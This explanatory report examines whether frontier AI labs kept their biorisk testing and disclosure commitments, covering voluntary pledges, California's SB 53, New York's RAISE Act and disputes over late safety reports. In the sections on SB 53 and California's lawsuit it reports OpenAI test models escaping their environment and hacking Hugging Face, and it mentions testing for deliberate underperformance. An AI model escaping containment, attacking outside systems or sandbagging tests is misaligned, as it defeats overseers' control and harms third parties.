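# Have AI labs kept their own biorisk commitments when releasing frontier models?

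## What the labs promised, and what the law now requires

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have promised governments and the public that they will test whether those models can help with biological weapons, report the results, and hold back any model they cannot make safe. The promises cover frontier models, meaning general-purpose models that are among the most capable of their time, although labs and critics disagree about which releases count. The question of whether the labs kept their word mainly concerns five American companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (through its AI lab, Google DeepMind), Meta and xAI. In April 2025, Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that critics believed Google had broken public commitments by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without a safety report.

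The timing of publication matters because problems become harder to remedy after release. If outside biologists can read the test results on the day a model comes out, they can point out a badly designed test or a weak safeguard while few people have used the model and the lab can still add filters or restrict access. A month later, millions of people may already have had access. A lab cannot undo the release of an open-weight model at all, because anyone can download and modify the model's files. Until a late report comes out, the public has only the lab's word for the results, though the delay does not show that the lab skipped the tests.

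### Basic concepts

A biorisk evaluation tests how far a model could help someone make or use a biological weapon. In a simple version, testers ask the model detailed questions about pathogens and laboratory work and compare its answers with those of experts. Other versions more closely resemble real misuse. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compares company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The report describes trials in which Anthropic examined how much its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model helped novices, and separate trials of whether the model could automate part of the work of acquiring a pathogen. All such results depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out a model's full ability, because weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is.

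The relevant measure is uplift, which is how much more a person can do with a model than without it. That comparison is hard to make. *SB 53* (2025), a legislative analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, recounts an MIT classroom exercise in which students using chatbots identified four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. The exercise had no comparison group working from search engines and textbooks, so it showed that chatbots would supply worrying information but not how much they added.

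A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which a lab has promised to strengthen its safeguards or stop. Safeguards include training the model to refuse, filtering its output, monitoring accounts, and protecting the model's files from theft. A safety report, which labs call a model card or system card, describes how a lab tested a model and what risks it found. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection observed that these reports "vary widely in detail and depth".

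### The White House commitments

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed on a list of voluntary commitments with the Biden administration. Eight more joined that September. xAI, which Elon Musk had announced only that July, was in neither group.

Two of the commitments are relevant to biological risk. The signatories agreed to have their own staff and outsiders adversarially test their models in areas that included biological, chemical and radiological risks. They also agreed to publish reports for "all new significant model public releases within scope", covering the safety evaluations they had run, including evaluations of dangerous capabilities as far as they could responsibly disclose them.

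Where the commitments mention particular models, the only models "within scope" are generative models more powerful overall than the "current industry frontier", with GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2 listed as examples of that frontier. If "current" means July 2023, almost every flagship model since 2024 is within scope. If the frontier moves with the industry, a model is within scope only when it overtakes everything already on the market, and a lab doesn't have to report on a new model that only matches a rival's. The list of named models fits the first reading, but the ordinary sense of "frontier" fits the second, and the signatories never settled which applies.

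The commitments did not set a deadline either. A promise to publish a report for a release most naturally means publishing it with the release, and critics have read it that way, but a lab that publishes three weeks later has broken no express term. The companies also said they intended the commitments to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force, so it is open to dispute how far the newer laws have replaced them.

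### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made a second and more detailed set of promises to the British and South Korean governments. All five labs signed, including xAI, according to *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy of the text in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents. These promises cover more models than the White House text, because they define a frontier model as one that can "match or exceed" the most advanced models.

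Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025. Each company was to set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable without adequate safeguards, and to explain how it would keep risk below them. If it could not do so, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". This is the firmest promise in either document, but each company sets its own thresholds, with input from governments and others, and judges for itself whether the remaining risk falls below them.

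The signatories also promised "public transparency" on how they carried all this out. They could withhold information if disclosing it would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree out of proportion to the benefit, but they were still to share the details with trusted parties such as their home governments. Each company must also explain how, "if at all", governments, academics and others take part in assessing its models, so a lab that used no outside testers could comply by saying so.

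The Seoul commitments require signatories to assess a model's risks before deploying it, but they set no deadline for publishing the results. A lab that tested a model in March, released it in April and published its report in May would have kept to the letter of the commitments. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) reports that when the lawmakers made that accusation over Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google spokesperson replied that the company was fulfilling its public commitments and named Seoul in particular. Critics of the release had also invoked the White House commitments, which require a report for each release. Neither text requires the report to be published on the day of release.

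### The labs' own safety frameworks

A safety framework starts from threat models, which are plausible routes from a model's abilities to a catastrophe. For each route, the lab sets a capability threshold and runs evaluations, typically before release and also during training, to see whether a model is approaching it. If so, the lab must add safeguards against misuse and theft, and if those fall short it must halt. In December 2025 METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks. Nine of them, including all five labs covered here, set conditions for halting deployment. Unlike the other four labs' frameworks, xAI's had no conditions for halting a model's development, no commitment to elicit its full capability, and no schedule for evaluations. The labs also measure uplift against different baselines. OpenAI compares a user of its model with someone who has the tools of 2021, while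 Google uses a baseline without generative AI. The table gives the biological thresholds as of December 2025; CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

| Lab | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Biological threshold in the lab's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Meaningful help to novices in creating known biological or chemical threats |
| Anthropic | Signed | Signed | Significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds in obtaining and deploying CBRN weapons |
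| Google | Signed | Signed | Uplift to actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm at severe scale |
| Meta | Signed | Signed | Uplift towards listed scenarios, such as low-skill groups carrying out complex biological work |
| xAI | Did not sign | Signed | Quantitative thresholds that rely heavily on benchmark scores |

### From promise to law

California was the first American state to make parts of this binding. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, then signed SB 53 in September 2025, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the enacted text, which places the law's main duties on "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

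Such a company must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. It must also publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with," releasing a new frontier model or a substantially changed version of an older one. The report must summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as this report. Catastrophic risk includes a model giving "expert-level assistance" with a biological weapon where that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

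The law now sets the release-day deadline that both voluntary texts lacked, but it leaves companies some leeway. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party, and the only exception is for access whose primary purpose is developing or evaluating the model. A lab might argue that a public release called a "preview" falls within that exception, but the label would not obviously put it there. The company's own framework describes how it decides when a modified model has changed enough to need a new report. A company may also redact its documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit.

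The law holds each company to its own framework and sets no safety standard itself. A company can change its framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The Seoul promise not to deploy a dangerous model therefore binds a company in California only to the extent that the company has written it into its framework. Only the state's Attorney General can sue, for at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of the revenue at which the heavier duties begin. Late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) defends the general design, in which the state lets companies devise their own practices because they hold most of the expertise, but makes them disclose the evidence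 and gives public bodies the means to check it.

The lawmakers' published arguments give only general support to the idea that the late reports of 2025 prompted this legislation. The legislature found that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient", but neither that finding nor the Assembly committee's analysis mentions a late report by any lab. In a September 2025 press release, *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, presented it as a way to codify existing voluntary commitments and create a level playing field. The bill's co-sponsors made a similar argument in a letter included in California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), calling the new duties "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". Anthropic, which supported the bill, warned that without it, labs might later cut back their disclosures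 to compete.

Bores, a sponsor of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, wrote in *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry’s race to the bottom* that companies had "failed to meet voluntary commitments", though he too cited no late report. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing models that they themselves had found to pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Of all these measures, that ban came closest to making the Seoul promise law. As MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a version close to California's before signing it in December 2025. The final version dropped the ban and cut maximum fines from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

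The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaces the original article with a new one that applies from 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish and follow a framework, as in California, and publish transparency reports before deploying new frontier models. They will have to report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. According to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), the law also creates a dedicated office, funded by fees on developers, that can issue rules.

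The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a July 2025 Code of Practice gives them a voluntary way to show compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Signatories must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached, and must write a framework and a report on each model. They must submit the model report to the Commission's AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. Those who file an interim version get a short extension. The public may see only a summary, which Senator Scott Wiener contrasted with California, where disclosures are less detailed but open to everyone. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale, and fine providers up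 to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

OpenAI lobbied against California's SB 53 in 2025, and in a public letter to Newsom it warned about the cost of compliance: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot". But in August 2026 it asked the state to strengthen the law. The month before, two models that OpenAI was testing internally had escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that this fell outside the law's disclosure rules. Under SB 53, loss of control over a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury.

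OpenAI now wants California to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for attempts to break into other organisations' systems, and to strengthen security throughout development. This would not change what a lab must publish about biological risk, or when. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs the AI-control company AI Squared, says the added expense could form a "moat" around established firms, but that the protections might still be needed.

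## Evidence from release dates: models shipped before their safety reports

Release dates show how long the public went without the results, but they can't establish on their own whether a lab broke its commitments, because neither set of voluntary commitments includes a deadline. The table counts from the day the public could first use a model, whatever the lab called the release.

| Model | Release | First safety report | Gap in days | Biorisk results in that report | Lab's explanation |
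|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI deep research | February 2025 | February 2025 | 22 | Yes | It had tested the tool rigorously |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 | No, but a later version had them | The release was "experimental" |
| OpenAI GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | None | – | – | It was "not a frontier model" |
| xAI Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 (date on the card) | 42 | Yes | An adviser said xAI had run tests |
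| xAI Grok 4 Fast | 19 September 2025 | 19 September 2025 | 0 | Yes | – |
| Google Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | November 2025 | Same month | Yes | – |
| Google Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October 2026 | October 2026 | Same month, with a safety post on release day | Yes | – |

### OpenAI's deep research

Deep research is a ChatGPT tool that searches the web at length and writes a referenced report. OpenAI launched it in February 2025 without a system card. The company said it had done "rigorous safety testing", but it didn't publish the card until 22 days later, according to TIME.

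OpenAI published the system card for deep research three weeks after paying subscribers began using the tool. The delay mattered particularly for biology, because OpenAI wrote in the card that its models were on the cusp of being able to help novices create known biological threats, the point at which its framework would rate them high risk. OpenAI could not easily have argued that deep research was only a product and so not covered by a promise about models, because the tool ran on a version of o3, which the company had not yet released in any other form.

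### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 and advertised it as ahead of its rivals "by meaningful margins". On 2 April a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The next day Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the report was not yet out because the release was "experimental". She said Google puts such models out in a limited way, collects feedback and improves them, then publishes a model card at the production launch. But as TIME pointed out, Google had already given the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

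Google released the first card, the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), on 16 April. It listed evaluations under Google's safety framework among the tests the company had run, but gave no results from them, and so no information about biological weapons. The only safety figures were automated scores, relative to an older Gemini model, on measures such as how often the model broke Google's content rules and how politely it refused. By contrast, the card had a full page of benchmark scores comparing the model with models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek.

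By then Google was calling the model a "preview", but it was the same model. The benchmark scores in the card came from the version released on 25 March, and Google used a footnote in a later edition to rename the model in the first card "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25)". The "experimental" defence therefore explains when Google published the card, but gives no reason to think the model was less risky during the three weeks without one.

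Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the documentation "meager" and saw in it "a race to the bottom on AI safety and transparency". *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) also quotes Google as calling any suggestion that it had reneged on its commitments "inaccurate".

On 28 April, 34 days after release, Google replaced the card with a 17-page version that described specific tests of dangerous capabilities. In the 9 May edition, Google reported that the model fell short of the company's CBRN threshold because, despite its detailed technical knowledge of biological, radiological and nuclear subjects, it could not consistently get a user through the hardest stages of making a weapon. In late June, Google published the fuller technical report it had promised.

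### Whether Google broke a promise

On 29 August 2025 the campaign group PauseAI UK published *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), an open letter to the head of Google DeepMind. The press counted 60 UK parliamentarians among the signatories, and the group's page now lists 63. The signatories called the release "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". They rejected the "experimental" label, arguing that a model anyone on the internet can use has been deployed "in every meaningful sense". They asked Google to adopt that definition of deployment, publish a timeline for its future safety reports, and state for each release which governments and outside groups had tested the model, and when.

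Their last request concerned a question that Google had avoided for months. In April, Google had not told reporters whether the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had examined Gemini 2.5 Pro. In August, it told TIME that it had shared the model with UK AISI and outside experts including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, but that UK AISI had received it only after the public release on 25 March. Google's general reply to the letter was that its models undergo "rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI", and that Gemini 2.5 was no exception. The reply was accurate but did not make clear that UK AISI had no access before the public release.

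PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* accuses Google of violating the spirit of the Seoul promise to assess risks before deployment, because its first report came weeks late and did not mention outside testing. It also accuses Google of explicitly violating the promise to explain outsiders' role in assessing a model, because Google did not answer when reporters asked.

Safety researchers disagreed about the letter online. One sceptic pointed out that Google's promise to report set no deadline, and said that Meta and xAI had done far worse. The sceptic preferred a deadline a month after release, arguing that a release-day deadline would rush the evaluations. Others replied that people naturally take a promise to report to mean in time to be useful, and that Google could have named a later date if it had meant one. They put more weight on UK AISI's late access than on the late model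 card. The sceptic eventually agreed that Google had not fully complied.

PauseAI's second charge is the stronger one. Google can say that it tested the model before release, and the Seoul text asks companies to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate", so giving UK AISI the model late breaks no express term. Google's silence for about five months about who took part is harder to reconcile with its promise to explain this, even though that promise has no deadline either. TIME's report doesn't establish some critics' further inference that no outsider had tested the model before release, because it dates only UK AISI's access, not the other three groups'.

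### GPT-4.1 and the "not a frontier model" defence

In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and said it would not publish a safety report for it. According to Kahn and Nolan, the company argued that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" because its reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, scored higher on many benchmarks. OpenAI released those two models the same week and published a safety report for them at the same time.

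Whether the defence works depends on how one reads the White House scope clause. If the clause refers to the frontier of July 2023, which included GPT-4, then GPT-4.1 was clearly in scope and OpenAI owed the public a report. OpenAI advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, which came out after GPT-4.

If the frontier moves with the industry, OpenAI has a good case that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, even without pointing to o3. Gemini 2.5 Pro was already on the market. In a comparison Google published in May, GPT-4.1 scored 66 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, while the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 84 percent. On Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, GPT-4.1 scored 5 percent and Gemini scored 19 percent. The broader Seoul definition would probably exclude GPT-4.1 as well. Google could not have used this defence for Gemini 2.5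 Pro because it had announced that the model led the field.

The moving frontier is a poor test of risk because it compares a model with its competitors, while the danger depends on what the model can do. OpenAI had tested GPT-4o and found some risks, all below the level at which it would have held the model back. GPT-4.1 was more capable, and as Kahn and Nolan noted, nobody outside the company could tell whether it had crossed that level. The report on o3 gives some indirect reassurance, because GPT-4.1 is weaker than o3 and so probably less useful to someone making a weapon. But general benchmarks are a rough guide to skill in biology, and a short report on GPT-4.1 would have shown whether it had crossed the level. California's law now ties the definition of a frontier model to computing power, so a rival's better model does not exempt a developer there from reporting.

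### xAI's Grok models

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 with no safety report. Within days, two researchers at rival labs criticised it in public. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist working on safety at OpenAI, called the way xAI had handled safety "completely irresponsible". Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the release "reckless" and a break with the practice of the other major labs.

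Barak and Marks both worked for companies that compete with xAI, which Barak disclosed in his post. But anyone could check their central claim, that xAI had published nothing, and Marks conceded that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had problems with their own release practices. His suggestion that xAI had made no attempt to assess the model's safety was weaker. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that the company had evaluated Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. xAI had not published the results, so outsiders could not confirm either account.

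xAI's model card for Grok 4 is dated 20 August 2025, 42 days after the launch, and includes tests of biological knowledge. On 29 August, TIME reported that xAI had still not released a safety report for the model. Either TIME missed the card or xAI posted it after its stated date. xAI had signed only the Seoul commitments, so the delay could have breached only those.

xAI's next model card, the *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), is dated 19 September, the day the model launched. xAI wrote that it had tested a near-final version before release, including for dual-use capabilities, meaning abilities that could serve both legitimate research and weapons work.

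The record for 2026 is harder to interpret. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) is dated 7 April and includes a CBRN assessment under the company's safety framework. xAI launched Grok 4.5 on 8 July, and that model's card is dated 14 July, although some press reports said the model had no card. If that was the first version, it came six days after launch. But labs change the date on a card when they revise it. Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, carried three different dates in less than a month. SB 53 was in force by then, but a developer may publish the report it requires separately from the system card, so the date on the Grok 4.5 card does not show that xAI broke the law.

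### Google's later reports

Google has reported much faster since the dispute. The *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* is dated 1 August 2025, the day Google released that model to subscribers and four weeks before the parliamentarians' letter. Google published a model card when it released Gemini 3 Pro that November and, in the same month, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, which separately covers the tests under its Frontier Safety Framework, including those for CBRN. A card for Gemini 3.1 Pro followed in February 2026. Google DeepMind now says on its *Frontier Safety* page that its standard practice is to publish full results in safety reports and summaries in model cards.

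Google released Gemini 4 Argon, its next flagship, in stages. Mills (2026), in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*, reported that on 30 September 2026 Google gave the model only to a group of trusted cybersecurity defenders, and that it was taking part in the US government's voluntary pre-release process. This was much closer to the limited release Doshi described in 2025 than the launch of Gemini 2.5 Pro was.

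Google gave developers and consumers access to Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). The same day, Dragan and Popa (2026) described Google's approach to the model's safety in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), dated October, is more than 90 pages long. Its CBRN chapter covers independent external testing and whether the model recognised that it was being tested and deliberately underperformed. In April 2025, three weeks after releasing an earlier model, Google had published no biorisk results.

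### Whether the tests came before the release

A lab may publish a safety report late because it tested late, or because it tested on time but was slow to write up the results. In April 2025, Bankston said the thin model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested that Google "hadn't finished its safety testing before releasing its most powerful model". He allowed that Google might instead have finished testing but now held back its results until a model reached all of its users.

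Google's own documents leave it unclear whether it ran these evaluations before release. In the first card, Google listed the evaluations under its safety framework among activities "held prior to release". The 9 May edition omits those words from that passage. In it, Google instead based its confidence on tests of the previous model, Gemini 2.0, which had indicated that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach any of the thresholds.

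The reason is that Google sets an alert level well below each threshold. If a model stays under the alert level, the company assumes that no model it develops before the next round of tests will reach the threshold. Under that rule, Google could release a new model before finishing any biological test on it and still be following its framework. The change of wording may be only an edit, and Google may well have tested Gemini 2.5 Pro for biological risk before 25 March, but neither edition gives the test dates.

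Google applied the same rule to the updated version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that it released on 6 May. It published the card covering that version three days later, which was quick for that spring, but the column for CBRN results reads "N/A" because Google relied on the tests of the March version. A short gap between release and report therefore doesn't prove that a lab tested the model it released, or that its tests were good.

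xAI's statement that it tested Grok 4 Fast before release is clearer than anything in Google's cards from that spring, but it too rests on the company's word. The parliamentarians had asked for something outsiders could check: the names of the testers for each model and the exact timing of their work.

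## Evidence from the labs' own rules: OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta

Labs often revise their safety frameworks, so whether a lab acted on its test results has to be judged against the version in force on the day of release. If a lab releases a model that an earlier version would have prohibited but the current one allows, it has not broken its current rules, though the public may be left with a weaker promise than the lab originally made.

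### OpenAI's "High" threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version dated 15 April 2025) sets two capability thresholds for biology and chemistry. A model reaches "High" if it can meaningfully help novices (people with a basic relevant technical background) create known biological or chemical threats. It reaches "Critical" if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, when connected to laboratory equipment, it can make a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention.

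At High, OpenAI must protect the model's files to a set standard and have safeguards against misuse in place before it releases the model. At Critical, it must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. An internal group of safety leaders reviews the safeguards, but *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

The High rule requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, calls this standard "super vague" because the same wording could apply to any level of danger. An outsider could show that OpenAI had released a High model with no safeguards, but would struggle to show that any safeguards it did have were insufficient.

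The April 2025 version also loosened an earlier limit. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk", but would now consider releasing one that posed a "critical risk" if a rival had already released something similar. OpenAI's conditions included publicly acknowledging any such adjustment and keeping its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Experts were split over the rewrite, and several praised OpenAI for publishing it voluntarily.

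In 2026, OpenAI said its upcoming Astra model had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had paused some internal work on the model until stronger security controls were ready. The Critical rule calls for a halt to development, so a partial pause would satisfy it only if OpenAI had already specified adequate safeguards for the work that continued.

### Which version OpenAI tested

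An earlier dispute concerned o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in December 2024 under the previous version of the framework. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that OpenAI had not tested the model it released. On some of OpenAI's own benchmarks, o1 had scored worse than its preview version, and an OpenAI employee acknowledged online that staff had not run some of those benchmarks on the release version.

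OpenAI disclosed in the system card that it had run its preparedness evaluations, which include biology, on a near-final version of the model. Outside testers had also worked on that version. OpenAI ran its other safety evaluations on the version it released on 5 December. The company judged that the results from the near-final version still applied, because the base model was the same and the later training had made only incremental improvements, such as better formatting and instruction following.

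Critics had already argued, when discussing GPT-4o, that OpenAI's original framework depended on testing the final model, whereas Anthropic's left a safety margin between rounds of tests. By that interpretation, OpenAI fell short of its own rule with o1. But OpenAI disclosed which version it had tested, and the kind of training it described would probably not enable a model to help a novice make a weapon if it couldn't already.

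Google faced a similar objection in February 2026, when it updated the Deep Think mode of Gemini 3. Its framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". The updated mode scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher's essay for the watchdog group the Midas Project, reports that Google first replied that the evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro covered the update, then added that it had run further ones. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running on that newer model.

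### Models that OpenAI treated as High in biology

OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology in July 2025, when it launched ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. The company said it was applying the High safeguards as a precaution, since it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) treats that coding model as High in biology "like other recent models".

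OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, extends the treatment to all three models in the GPT-5.6 family, including Luna, the cheapest. According to OpenAI, classifiers monitor the two larger models as they write and can stop an unsafe answer partway through, while other systems look for suspicious patterns across many conversations. The company also used more than 700,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. It reserves the most sensitive biological abilities for users it trusts.

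In these releases OpenAI did what its High rule asks, and did so before it had proof that the rule applied.

### The missing risk tiers

The most serious allegation about OpenAI's reporting under California law concerns a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published on 28 May 2026 and designated as the safety framework that SB 53 requires. It covers four categories of risk: cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It describes three tiers for CBRN, and the upper two repeat the Preparedness Framework's biological thresholds almost word for word.

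| What the model can do | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Give minimal advantage over public information, or minor help to experts | Below High | Tier 1 |
| Give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats | High: safeguards before release | Tier 2 |
| Enable experts to create highly dangerous new threats, or make a biological threat without human intervention | Critical: halt development until adequate safeguards are specified | Tier 3 |

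The newer document does not tie particular safeguards to each tier. It contains a general promise not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, but not the Preparedness Framework's rule that OpenAI must halt development at Critical. It is broader in that it covers incidents on the smaller scale set by SB 53, while the Preparedness Framework addresses thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

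In September 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 at least three times that year. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full models in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, and had not assigned any of them a tier in any category.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It said it shares its findings through system cards and safety frameworks, and that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. OpenAI (2026) had used the same phrase when it announced the newer document in May, so this defence predates the complaint.

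Readers lose little information about biology from the omission. OpenAI still assessed the models under the older framework, and because "High" and Tier 2 have nearly the same definition, a reader of the GPT-5.6 card can work out the probable tier. More information is missing about loss of control, because the Preparedness Framework has no category that fully covers it. Harmful manipulation is a weaker example for the Midas Project, because OpenAI called its approach to that risk exploratory and set out no numbered tiers.

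Whether OpenAI broke the law depends partly on how firmly it committed to using risk tiers and publishing them. It wrote that it estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and it did not expressly promise to publish the tier for each model. But it also wrote that it reviews the tiers in each category before accepting the remaining risk, and that it documents its assessment results in a report on each model. If it followed that procedure, it should have tiers to disclose, at least for CBRN, cyber offence and loss of control. If it used only the older framework, it departed from the procedure it had designated for California.

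The Midas Project had made another complaint under SB 53 in February 2026, alleging that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI rated High for cyber risk, without the required safeguards against the model misbehaving. Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's reply that the wording of the requirement was "ambiguous" and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act independently for long periods. Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler rejected that reading.

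### California's response

California has since sued OpenAI, but over hacking. In late September, the state served a subpoena on the company as part of its investigation into the attack on Hugging Face. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) adds that the department was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed the lawsuit in mid-November. The California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards.

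The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* invokes the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. It alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and that the company admitted to losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint's opening account of the case deals with cyberattacks and raises neither biological risk nor the missing tiers.

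The suit shows how hard it can be to check a lab's conduct from outside, even with legal powers. According to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026), the state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with publicly available information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

### Anthropic's stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4

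Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy groups safeguards into AI Safety Levels. The third level, ASL-3, has two parts. One limits misuse for CBRN weapons, mainly through classifiers that screen conversations as they happen, backed by monitoring and rewards for people who report ways around the safeguards. The other makes the model's files harder to steal. Both were called for once a model reached the policy's CBRN threshold.

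Anthropic first applied ASL-3 on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had clearly ruled out that earlier models crossed the threshold for this standard, but said it could no longer do so for Opus 4 because of the model's knowledge of CBRN weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but its policy allowed it to adopt ASL-3 while it continued testing. Confirming this would have required strong evidence about what novices could achieve with the model's help, and waiting for that evidence would have left the public using the model under weaker safeguards.

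But eight days before the release, Anthropic had revised its policy so that ASL-3 security no longer had to withstand "sophisticated insiders", broadly meaning employees with privileged access to the systems that handle the model's files. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, accused Anthropic of quietly weakening the requirement just before it had to meet it.

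Anthropic did publish the revision, and the amended standard still covered many outside attackers. Theft by an employee with privileged access is also unusually hard to prevent. But a threshold is supposed to fix the required safeguards before a lab feels pressure to release a model, and changing them a week before release defeats that purpose, even if the change is technically reasonable.

A second dispute concerned ASL-4, the next level up. In the first version of the policy, in September 2023, Anthropic promised to define that level, including the tests for it, before it first trained an ASL-3 model. Critics said in May 2025 that it had released Claude Opus 4 without keeping this promise. Anthropic regarded the 2023 text as outdated. It had restructured the policy in October 2024, so that safety levels became sets of safeguards and the policy listed the capability thresholds separately.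 In March 2025 it added a higher CBRN threshold, for models that could help moderately resourced state weapons programmes.

By the time of the release, Anthropic had described the next dangerous biological capability but had not set out a full ASL-4 standard of safeguards. It had followed the policy then in force. Whether it also kept its 2023 promise depends on whether a company can release itself from a public commitment by publishing a new version of its policy.

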